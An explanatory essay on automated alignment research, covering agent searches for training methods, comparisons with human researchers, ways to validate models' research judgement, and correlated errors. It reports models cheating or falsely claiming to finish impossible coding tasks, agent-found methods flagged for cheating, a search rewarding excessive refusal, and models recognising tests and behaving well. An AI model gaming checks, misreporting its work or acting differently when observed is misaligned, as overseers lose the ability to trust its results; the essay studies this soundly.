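"Deception" has a narrow meaning here. A program can prompt a small model with a question neutrally, repeat the question under pressure, and compare the answers. The deception project would need to detect whether a capable model is hiding its aims, which is much harder to score.

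### Whether the gains were real

Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the search's top-scoring method beat the untrained model. The gains also held when they applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also tested the models with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and scores the worst response. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. The monitoring system flagged cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, and none of the flagged methods became a reported result.

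The trained models lost some general ability. Their instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A second version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes capability as "largely" preserved.

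The April method had failed to improve a production model, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran a search directly on one. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data that would improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of data and closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. This is impressive for so little data, but the audit covered only the same ten failures, and Anthropic's training has to deal with many others.

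### Thirty ideas from researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best closed 67%. The results were closer on deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

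The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the second version of the paper calls their methods "one-shot". This is a serious handicap under the scoring rule, because a proposal that fixes two benchmarks and narrowly misses a third gets zero. An agent with the same result can see which benchmark it missed and try again half an hour later. All the human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, though failing a capability check also gives a zero.

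Chen, Wen and Kirchner also caution that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The hidden benchmarks and the audits show that the agents' gains were not just luck, but luck may explain some of their margin over the human ideas.

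The study therefore treats this as evidence for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison of people with agents. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine them. The costs support this, since an agent used about $4 of model time per hour and the human researchers received $150 per hour. The study gives little reason to think that the agents had better taste than the human researchers, but it does show that a few hours of testing can be more useful than a day of careful thought by someone who cannot test anything.

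### Starting the search from a human idea

People might still help by pointing the agents in a good direction. To test this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs, each from a different one of the 30 human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting points. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well.

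For these failures, a researcher's choice of starting point had little lasting value. One likely reason is that every run began with the same survey of the literature, which the human researchers presumably knew too. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were essentially the same: train the model to keep giving its own honest answer when a prompt pressures it to say something else. If the agents would have found an approach anyway, suggesting it to them saves at most a few hours.

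Giving a team several different human ideas didn't help either. On jailbreaks, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran seven teams with no human idea, seven that shared one idea and seven whose five agents each had a different one. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The five ideas made the early search more varied, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

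This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a lot. The April agents ran on a weaker model, had no prepared literature survey, and started from vague directions rather than complete proposals. Any of these could explain the difference. The August result rests on more runs, so it is probably the better guide for problems with a large literature, but the April result may be more relevant when little has been published.

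Both studies use "research direction" more narrowly than a team would when planning its next six months. The human ideas were methods for fixing a failure that somebody had already chosen and measured, so the 30 runs don't test whether a researcher's guidance would help an agent decide which failure to work on.

### How the agents settled on one approach

For each failure, the agents mostly used one family of methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique adapted from a published paper. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. The agents did switch families on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty when another family began to score better, but they mainly combined and refined methods from the literature.

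Refinement was often enough. Across the ten failures, the agents' performance had no clear relation to how widely they explored. They reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search.

One experiment suggests that the choice of approach can matter much more than the number of attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner restricted a team working on sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The team could build almost any examples it liked and tried more methods than any comparison team, but it closed only 4.5% of the gap. Another team was also allowed to use a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself, and closed 18.7%. A team with no such restrictions closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. Hundreds more attempts might have helped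 the first team very little without the right technique.

In this case the literature already contained the right technique, and the unrestricted agents found it. If the literature favoured a poor approach, agents that followed it could spend the whole search improving that approach. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to counter this in two further runs by allowing only methods that another model rated as surprising. The resulting method did much better than the one from the ordinary search in the Petri audits for power seeking, but worse on sycophancy.

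Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar reliance on known methods. They had a model classify 540 of the final solutions in their study, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent any either, so this is weak evidence that people should do the searching. It suggests that neither group needed a new idea to do well on problems of this kind.

### What people still had to judge

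Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the ten failures, the target models and the benchmarks, and wrote the rules. They picked models that had plenty of room to improve, and before accepting a benchmark they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. Bowkis and colleagues expect this arrangement early in automation, with agents optimising the measures while people set the targets and judge whether a better score reflects a safer model.

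The choice of benchmarks largely determined whether the search found anything useful. When one team could see only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Three teams that each worked from a single jailbreak benchmark had much the same problem.

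Even with several benchmarks, scores can keep rising without much real improvement. On deception, Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited four methods from different points in the ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, so moving from the middle to the top brought no measurable benefit in the audit. On prompt injection, the winner was only slightly safer than the method in the middle. This evidence covers only eight methods, but it is a reason to check periodically whether a search is still improving what people care about.

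Writing the rules also required foresight. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, twelve agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. The highest-scoring version scored 48.0, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.6, but it also refused more harmless requests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had expected agents to find this shortcut and had made excessive refusal a ground for rejection, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Without the rule, the search would have selected a model that looked much safer partly because it was less willing to help.

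All of this judgement concerns what to measure, and it is hardest to replace when a failure has no benchmark, because an agent then has no score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training a model to forecast such failures from the record of earlier models, or building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. The second proposal would save a lot of work, but somebody would first have to notice the examples and recognise that they mattered. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes about the April study in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), and says the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively.

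Search also loses much of its advantage when experiments are slow. Training 150 methods for 30 minutes each takes 75 hours on one processor. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took three days, testing 150 methods would take 450 days, or 90 days with five tests running at a time. A team with more processors could run all 150 at once, but the agents choosing the methods could not then use the result of one test to choose the next.

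Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. One remedy they propose is to train a model to predict which methods will work, so that agents run long experiments only on the most promising ones. Making those predictions would again require something like research taste.

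## How a model's research judgement could be validated

Before a team lets a model decide which long experiments to run, it needs evidence that the model chooses well. It can compare the model's choices with experts' opinions, the results of experiments, the outcomes of finished projects, or what happens when somebody funds the choices. The quicker and cheaper comparisons mostly give less direct evidence of what the team cares about, which is whether the research was worth doing.

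### Agreement with held-out experts

The quickest test is to check whether a model prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers whose opinions it has never seen. This takes weeks rather than years and works for problems that have no benchmark, but it can't detect mistakes the experts share.

It also needs more comparisons than one might expect. A judge who guesses on *n* independent pairs gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. For 92 pairs, the size of TASTE, that is 5.2 percentage points, so guessing lands between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. A judge whose true accuracy was 60% would score above that range only about half the time. The number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of telling such a judge from a guesser is:

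*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection, and the 0.1 is the difference between 60% and 50%. Distinguishing a judge that is right 65% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time takes about 740 pairs.

Testing many models makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored nearly 60% on average, which is what Claude Fable 5 scored. Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning, which is some evidence that its score wasn't only luck. The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's rating and 62% when asked for its own opinion. Trying several wordings and reporting only the best score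 would probably make a model that was guessing look skilled.

All these figures assume that the pairs are independent, but in TASTE four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. A judge that rates one of them low may get ten answers right or wrong together. If answers on pairs sharing one of these proposals had a correlation of 0.3 (an assumed figure) and the rest were independent, the 92 pairs would provide only as much information as about 42 independent ones, and a judge that guessed could score anywhere from 35% to 65%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56% on the whole benchmark but 40% when pairs containing the four proposals were excluded. Adding new proposals would therefore improve a new benchmark more than pairing old ones in new ways.

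### What a given accuracy is worth

A team usually has more than two proposals to choose from, so it needs to know what accuracy on pairs is worth when picking from a longer list. Suppose every proposal has a true worth, the judge gives it a score, and the two are jointly normal with correlation *r*. In other words, both follow bell curves and the relation between them is equally strong among poor and excellent proposals. For two proposals picked at random, the difference in worth and the difference in score also have correlation *r*, and the chance that both differences point the same way is:

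pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

As *r* rises from 0 to 1, the arcsine rises from 0 to π/2 and the judge's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to *r* = 0.31, and 77% to *r* = 0.75.

Suppose the team funds whichever of ten proposals the judge scores highest. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Because the team picks by score rather than by actual worth, the funded proposal's worth is on average only *r* × 1.54 standard deviations above that of a proposal picked at random. With a hundred proposals, 2.51 replaces 1.54.

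| Judge | Correlation with worth | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate on worth | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 70% accurate on worth | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| 77% accurate on worth | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.88 |
| 83% accurate on a proxy | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

A gain of 0.48 puts the average funded project at about the 68th percentile of the proposals, and a gain of 1.15 puts it at about the 88th. Even the 60% judge would therefore be worth consulting if its advice cost almost nothing. Giving it a hundred proposals instead of ten helps, but less than replacing it with a 70% judge.

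The fourth row is for a judge that predicts a proxy, such as the model that Tong and colleagues trained on citations, which picked the more cited paper about 83% of the time. That accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.86 with the proxy. The proxy's own correlation with worth is assumed to be 0.4, because nobody has measured the worth of research well enough to calculate it. If the judge's scores are related to worth only through the proxy, their correlation with worth is 0.86 × 0.4, or 0.34. The judge would then pick the worthier of two proposals only 61% of the time, and choosing its top-scoring proposal out of ten would gain about 0.53. Even a perfect predictor of the proxy would gain only 0.62, so better predictions can do little to make up for a poor proxy.

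A bell curve may describe the worth of research projects poorly, because a few projects matter enormously. If the logarithm of worth follows a bell curve instead, the same formulas apply, but a gain multiplies a project's worth rather than adding to it. For example, if a project one standard deviation better were worth three times as much, a gain of 0.48 standard deviations would make the typical funded project 1.7 times as valuable, and a gain of 1.15 would make it 3.5 times as valuable.

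A more worrying assumption is that the judge is equally good at every level of proposal quality. NeurIPS reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than at finding the best ones, and using a judge like that to pick a single winner would help less than the table suggests. The ten proposals must also be separate ideas, because choosing among ten versions of the same idea helps little.

Finally, the formula needs accuracy on randomly chosen pairs, but benchmark builders tend to keep the clear cases. When Baig and colleagues compared confident ratings of proposals for different questions, agreement was 64% for score gaps of at least one point and 79% for gaps of at least two. TASTE requires a gap of at least two points, which is roughly two standard deviations of all the scores its researchers gave.

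Testing a judge only on pairs that differ widely in worth could double the apparent value of its advice. Suppose the labels are exactly right and the test keeps only pairs at least two standard deviations apart in worth. A judge that scored 77% on this test would be right on only about 62% of random pairs. Choosing the candidate it ranks highest of ten would then gain 0.57 standard deviations of worth on average, instead of the 1.15 implied by 77% accuracy on random pairs. Real labels contain errors, so these figures are only a guide.

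### Predictions registered before the experiments run

Researchers can test a model's judgement against facts instead of opinions by having it commit to predictions before anyone runs the experiments. The results then can't have leaked into its training data, and its developers can't reinterpret a vague answer afterwards.

Researchers should also fix the test in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to do this. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their data, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds, along with a rule for which future models would count. They then ran the registered test on the six eligible models released later. Nobody could have adjusted the settings to suit those models, because the models did not exist yet.

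Registration doesn't guarantee that a good score reflects skill. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) includes a dated record of attempts to predict A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. In the first attempt, on 67 cases, the model's reported accuracy came from exploiting how common each outcome was in the collection. Two later versions did no better than chance once the researchers adjusted for this. In another attempt, prompts that a model had written to improve the predictions contained memorised identifiers of individual cases. The researchers discovered this only through a forensic audit.

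The same trap exists in AI research. If 70% of an agent's proposals make a model worse, a forecaster that always predicts failure will be right 70% of the time and useless for choosing. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

The chance level depends on how often the forecaster gives each answer and how often each answer is right. For the forecaster that always predicts failure, the chance level is 70%, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.7)/0.3 = 0.

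A team can also register the choice of topic. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a research agent saves its plans and topic-selection records to append-only files before running the experiments that depend on them. Its records also list every human input, so a reader can check how much of the choice was the agent's own. The instructions forbid the agent to read the records of earlier runs, but nothing technically prevents it from doing so.

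Registered predictions can show whether a model can predict what will work, which helps assess its judgement of tractability. Like other forecasts of results, they are much less useful for assessing its judgement of importance. A team could register broader predictions, such as whether two outside groups will be using a method within a year, but it would have to wait a year for the answer, and popularity is only a proxy for importance.

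### Backtests on finished projects

A backtest avoids waiting for new projects to finish by using projects that finished after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model reads only what was available before the results came out and picks the projects it considers most promising. The testers then compare its picks with how the projects turned out.

Alignment research can take years to prove its worth, which makes a model's judgement of it hard to test. A test that allows two years for a project's value to become clear needs a model with a training cutoff at least two years ago, and results from a model that old are weak evidence about a current model's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs to compare training methods instead. If a training method improves an old model's choices on projects the model has never seen, the same method might improve a new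 model too.

Testers also have to check whether the models were trained on the answers. *IdeaTaste* compares models' proposals with papers from 2026, and two of its six models finished training before then. Those two matched more of the human ideas than the newer models did, even though some of the newer models may have been trained on the papers. Leakage therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the newer models' scores much, although the models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The benchmark's maintainers also plan to score proposals written today against papers that haven't been written yet, which rules out leakage but means that testers must again wait for results.

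Gaps in the published record also limit backtests. If a model selects a project that nobody carried out, there is no result to score it by, and the model gets no credit for avoiding a project that failed and went unpublished.

A backtest should also score the choice of question separately from the study design. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A single overall score could have hidden the models' weakness in choosing questions.

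### Continuing a real project from its logs

Bowkis and colleagues also propose taking the documents, meeting notes and code from a finished project, cutting the record off partway through, and comparing how a model and a person would continue the project. This tests how well the model decides whether to persist or change course, which comparisons of short proposals don't test.

Anthropic's test on 129 research detours worked this way, and its best model's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is partly reassuring, because the judge, another Claude model, did not simply favour Claude's suggestions.

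The two results can be combined to see how often a model would have to face a detour to be the better guide overall. If a share *f* of all decisions are like the detours and the rest are like the strong moments, the model wins this share of comparisons:

0.64 × *f* + 0.20 × (1 − *f*)

This exceeds one half only if *f* is above 68%. Researchers presumably make bad moves less often than that, so replacing all their choices with the model's would probably have made these sessions worse. But the model could help if a researcher asked for its advice mainly when the work was going badly. The calculation ignores decisions that were neither poor nor strong, and it gives every win equal weight.

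Because a log records only the path that people took, the judge could see where the human's step led but had to imagine the result of the model's step. A better test would copy the project at the chosen moment and let two equally capable agents continue, one from each suggestion, so that the judge could compare actual results. This is practical when a step takes an hour, but testing a decision to drop a whole line of research this way would mean funding two projects.

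### A randomised trial of research choices

The most direct test is to fund the research a model chooses. Jaffe and Sherburn did something close to this on a small scale. Models and human experts each had up to 40 hours on one processor, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments without being told whether a person or a model had designed them. Participants saw their scores on one dataset, but their final scores came from a hidden one. This design separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at coding, but it doesn't test the choice of problem.

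Their results also show why a trial should name its main outcome in advance. Experimental taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by the compute that models need to match an expert. The doubling time is 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, when taste is measured instead by models' final scores relative to the expert's.

A trial of research directions could borrow its scale from Anthropic's Fellows Program, where two researchers spend four months on a project and each has $15,000 of compute a month. That makes $120,000 of compute per project. One possible design is:

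| Part of the trial | Design |
|---|---|
| Proposals | 400 alignment proposals by people and models, in one format, in 40 groups of ten |
| Arms | From each group, one proposal picked by the model, one by a panel of experienced researchers and one by lottery |
| Teams | Assigned to projects at random, without knowing who picked them |
| Budget | Up to 120 projects, costing $14.4 million in compute and 80 person-years of work |
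| Main outcome | Blinded assessors' ratings of each project's value to alignment, two years after it ends |
| Other outcomes | The same ratings when the project ends, successful replication, and use by other groups |
| Delay | About two and a half years |

Because all the arms draw on the same proposals, assessors can't tell from the writing style whether a model made the choice. They should still guess who picked each project, so that the organisers can check whether the blinding worked. Without the lottery, if the model and the panel did equally well, the organisers couldn't tell whether either was better than chance. If two arms pick the same proposal, the organisers fund it once and count it for both. If a team changes course halfway through, its results still count for whoever picked the original proposal, because that choice led to them, even if by accident.

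The panel would have to make its choices without AI advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI agent. In 86% of cases, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. A panel that discussed the proposals with a model could likewise adopt the model's choices, and the validation trial would then find no difference between the arms. The assessors would also have to judge the results without AI advice.

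Forty groups are enough to detect only a large difference. With an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable difference between two arms is roughly:

2.8 × √(2/40) ≈ 0.63 standard deviations of the assessors' ratings

A model with 60% accuracy and a panel with 77% would differ by 0.67 (1.15 − 0.48), which the trial could barely detect even if the ratings measured worth perfectly. Luck in execution and disagreement among assessors would make the difference harder to detect. If the panel's real accuracy on unfiltered pairs were closer to 62%, the difference would be about 0.1 and the trial would need more than 1,500 groups. A realistic trial could therefore show that a model was much worse than the panel, or that either was much better than a lottery, but not which of two similar judges was better.

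Developers would also have replaced the model several times by the time the results came in. The lottery projects would make the trial useful for longer, because they are a random sample of proposals with known outcomes. Any later model whose knowledge cutoff came before the results could rank these proposals. But with only 40 projects, a correlation of 0.31 between ranking and outcome would be barely distinguishable from zero.

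Using AI agents to run the projects would cut the cost and might allow hundreds of groups. But the trial would then cover only projects that agents can complete, such as those with quick experiments and clear scores, which require the least taste. A sensible first step would be a trial on projects lasting a few days, with a smaller number of four-month projects to see whether the same judges do well on both.

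### When the test differs from the real task

Even the expensive trial relies on people to rate the finished work. After two years, they will still not be able to tell whether many alignment projects made a dangerous future model safer. To describe this difficulty, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is what the developer wants an agent to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. Here, the true task is choosing research directions that reduce the risk from future models, and the proxy might be predicting experimental results or researchers' preferences.

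A high score on the proxy task is evidence about the true task only if skill at one carries over to the other. Measuring this directly requires a way to evaluate performance on the true task, and if developers had one, they would have less need of the proxy. The proxy can therefore validate a model's skill at the true task only if someone has good reason to predict that the skill will transfer or finds a way to evaluate the true task.

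Some people expect training on a growing range of checkable tasks to improve performance on uncheckable ones. They can cite models' writing, which is already good although no program can verify good prose. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably recognise good writing, so developers have been able to train for it with human feedback. Skill at writing is then weak evidence that a model will learn to judge research directions, where human feedback is unreliable.

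The link between the proxy and the true task must also hold when the model moves from training to real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this, because developers can keep training a model on data from its actual work. That seems likely to help less with choosing research directions than with most tasks, because feedback on a direction chosen in 2028 would take years to arrive.

### Predicting which skills transfer

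The first way to validate a model's research judgement is to understand generalisation well enough to predict it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest simulating the problem with cases whose answers are now known. A team could take three copies of an older model and train one to predict experimental results, one to predict experts' preferences and one to rate arguments. The team would then test all three on research completed after the model's training cutoff to see which kind of training had improved their choices most.

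If the same kind of training worked best in several fields and for several generations of models, the team would have some reason to use it on a current model. They also suggest looking for an explanation inside the models or in learning theory. An explanation would be more useful than a pattern because the team might be able to use it to predict when the pattern will fail.

The simulation includes only projects whose worth has become clear, but alignment's hardest choices concern projects whose worth may stay unclear until it is too late. Whether good judgement transfers from the first kind to the second is also untested. How serious this problem is depends on why a project's worth is unclear. If the only reason is that the experiment takes a long time, a judge that is accurate on quick experiments may well be accurate on slow ones. If people lack the concepts to recognise success, past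 successes may be a poor guide.

### Splitting the judgement into parts

The second approach is scalable oversight, a set of methods for helping people supervise work they couldn't reliably judge unaided. The simplest methods improve human judgement directly, for instance by training the judges or using structured discussion. The discussions in TASTE are a small example. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this will be enough, and consider methods that divide a hard judgement into easier ones.

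For instance, instead of asking whether the deception project is worth six months, a team could ask a model to defend four claims:

1. The team can train a model to deceive in a controlled way.
2. A detector can identify those deceptions more often than existing methods do.
3. A detector that works on those models will also work on a model that became deceptive by itself.
4. Developers would use such a detector.

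A small experiment could test the first claim within weeks. The second needs a longer experiment, but it would give a clear result. The third is difficult to judge, and experts may disagree about it. The team could ask developers about the fourth. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting a judgement into parts is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They add that nobody yet knows how often this is true of alignment research.

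Debate, another such method, is meant to find the part that matters most. Two AI agents argue for opposite answers, and each attacks the weakest point in the other's case. In this example, the agent arguing against the project would presumably attack the third claim. The human judge could then concentrate on that claim instead of assessing the whole proposal. The method depends on bad arguments being easier to expose than to make look good.

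The answers are hard to combine into an overall judgement. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows strictly from the parts, so one false step refutes the whole, but the case for a research direction is usually probabilistic. Suppose each of the four claims is 80% likely to be true and the project succeeds only if all of them are. If the claims are independent, the chance of success is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they all depend on one underlying assumption and are true or false together, the chance is 80%. The same four accurate judgements can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on how the claims are related, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no satisfactory way to deal with this.

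Splitting also tests only one direction at a time, but a team has to choose between several. Even with good answers about the deception project, the team would still have to decide whether it matters more than the supervision project.

### Tests where experts know the answer

Methods of oversight also need validating. Bowkis and colleagues propose doing this with tasks that specialists can check reliably but non-specialists can't. Non-specialists judge the work with and without the method, and comparing their judgements with the specialists' answers shows how much the method helped.

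Suppose non-specialists pick the better of two research plans 55% of the time unaided and 70% of the time after an AI debate, while specialists are right 90% of the time. The debate has closed 15 points of the 35-point gap between unaided non-specialists and specialists, or 43%. A good test would also include debates in which the more persuasive agent defends the worse plan, because a method that makes people more confident without making them more accurate would be worse than no method at all.

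For research taste, the specialists would need to know which plan was better, and the low agreement in TASTE suggests that they often don't for current alignment proposals. The better plan is easier to identify once the research is finished, so the organisers could use past projects from another science if the value of those projects is now well established. They would recruit judges who don't know how the projects turned out. The AI agents would need a knowledge cutoff that predates the results, because otherwise they could repeat what they remembered.

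These tests would show whether a method can raise people to the level of existing experts, but not whether it would work on questions that no expert can answer. A method that failed them would be a poor candidate for those harder questions.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a test in which one group has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another group tries to find them with AI help. The organisers know where the errors are, so they can score the search even when the papers are too difficult for most reviewers. To test research judgement, the organisers could plant a proposal that depends on a claim an unpublished experiment has already refuted, and see whether the reviewers or the model question that claim before recommending the project.

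## Shared errors and who should choose the directions

Organisers who plant a false claim in a research proposal know what reviewers should find, but nobody knows this when a model recommends real research directions. The model's taste could be slightly wrong in a way that reviewers never notice, and a laboratory could follow its advice for years even if no person or model intended harm.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on this danger of research that convinces everyone but is wrong. They set aside deliberate sabotage, which could exploit the same weaknesses and would be harder to catch. They also set aside the case where people and agents work honestly but find no way to align the next model, because the developers would then know that they had failed.

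### How honest mistakes get past reviewers

Training a model for reviewers' approval affects which mistakes remain. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 proposals have a serious flaw, which is obvious in 80 and subtle in 20. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. If the developer then trains the model to write proposals that reviewers approve, this removes most of the obvious flaws but does little about the subtle ones. It may even add subtle flaws if reviewers reward something like overstated importance.

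| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After training, subtle flaws unchanged | 4 | 20 | about 6 | about 18 |
| After training, subtle flaws doubled | 4 | 40 | about 8 | about 36 |

In the second row, the model has improved, but by much less than reviewers would think after finding 6 flaws instead of 74. In the third row, they would be almost as pleased, even though they would be missing more flaws than before the training.

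Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A program can expose errors like those, but it can't check whether a model has overstated how promising a research direction is.

Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as giving a file a name that reveals a test. Models can recognise who wrote a text from slight clues, so the style of a test can also give it away, and this is harder to notice. Suppose a model choosing deception research projects favours those in which it writes the test conversations itself. The models under test may recognise its style and behave well, and all the projects would then share a fault that no human reviewer thought to look for.

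The amount of work makes careful review harder. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the same time in August 2026, according to company figures reported by 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*. Some arguments about very capable systems may also rest on concepts that people can't follow, however much time they have. And agents may come to devise the measures as well as the methods. People invented the "performance gap recovered" measure, but if an agent invented its successor, any flaw in the new measure would carry over to every project that tried to raise the score.

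Human research contains undetected errors too, but Carlsmith thinks a human colleague's work may still be easier to judge, because people look at the process as well as the product and usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research rather than to please them. He thinks such evidence may be harder to get about an AI.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Even sound individual studies can mislead people who combine them badly. Suppose a developer has ten studies, all concluding that a new model is safe, and each has a 0.2 chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is:

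0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or about one in ten million

If all ten studies rest on one assumption, and are wrong exactly when that assumption is wrong, the chance is 0.2. Each study is as reliable as before, but the other nine add no evidence beyond the first.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the "persona selection model", roughly the idea that training selects one of the characters a model learned to imitate from text. A reader who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident that the next model isn't scheming.

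A small shared risk is enough to cause most of the trouble. Let *c* be the chance that the shared assumption fails and makes every study wrong, and let *q* be each study's separate chance of error when the assumption holds:

chance that all ten are wrong = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*¹⁰

With *c* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.158, each study still has a 0.2 chance of being wrong. But the probability that all ten are wrong is about 0.05, nearly 500,000 times what it would be if the studies were independent. An eleventh study of the same kind would hardly change that probability, but a study that tested the assumption could change it a lot.

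Comparing studies two at a time may not reveal that their errors are dependent. Suppose studies A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three are then independent, yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a later model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

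A developer could rely on a few key papers instead, but then a person or a model has to choose them well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent run a small number of new studies designed to capture the main lessons of a large collection of research. A second agent would try to predict the collection's conclusions from the new studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. This would leave people less to check. However, if the second agent shared a mistaken assumption with the collection, it could predict the conclusions very well and the mistake would remain.

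### A portfolio chosen by one model

The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory's set of research directions. Suppose a model chooses ten, and the laboratory badly needs at least one to succeed.

| Ten directions | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 3 | 97% |
| All dependent on one assumption | 30% | 3 | 30% |
| Weaker but independent | 10% | 1 | 65% |

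The first two portfolios have the same expected number of successes, so a test that scores a model's choices one by one, such as pairwise accuracy, would rate them equally. The third portfolio would score much lower on such a test, but it is more than twice as likely as the second to produce at least one success.

Real portfolios fall between these extremes, and concentrating on one assumption helps if the assumption is right, because teams can build on one another's results. Human researchers don't choose directions independently either, since they read the same papers and apply to the same funders. The concern about models is that one system could replace many partly independent judges.

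An AI system's choices of research directions would probably be narrow, since models' ideas are more alike than people's, and *IdeaTaste* found that generating many more proposals helped little. Models from different companies also share preferences, so using several may not help much.

Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports that a short protocol in an agent's instructions can keep agents from duplicating one another's projects. To get agents to adopt the protocol, Fantl's team wrote a web page about it and put a link in the search results of about 5,300 agents that were looking for a research direction. The agents ran on six Claude and GPT models. The team tried about 50 versions to see which wording made agents more likely to open the page and follow the protocol.

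That experiment measured whether agents adopted the protocol, not whether they did better research. Spreading agents across projects prevents duplication but doesn't remove an assumption that all the projects share. If one web page can influence how thousands of agents choose, a mistake on that page could spread to all of them.

People could correct a narrow portfolio if they kept using their own judgement. But automation bias makes people less vigilant. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of this bias when they warn that pressure to review quickly will make people miss more errors. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also mostly followed their agents. None of this evidence comes from people choosing research directions. They may care more about the outcome of that choice, but they would also wait much longer to find out that the model was wrong.

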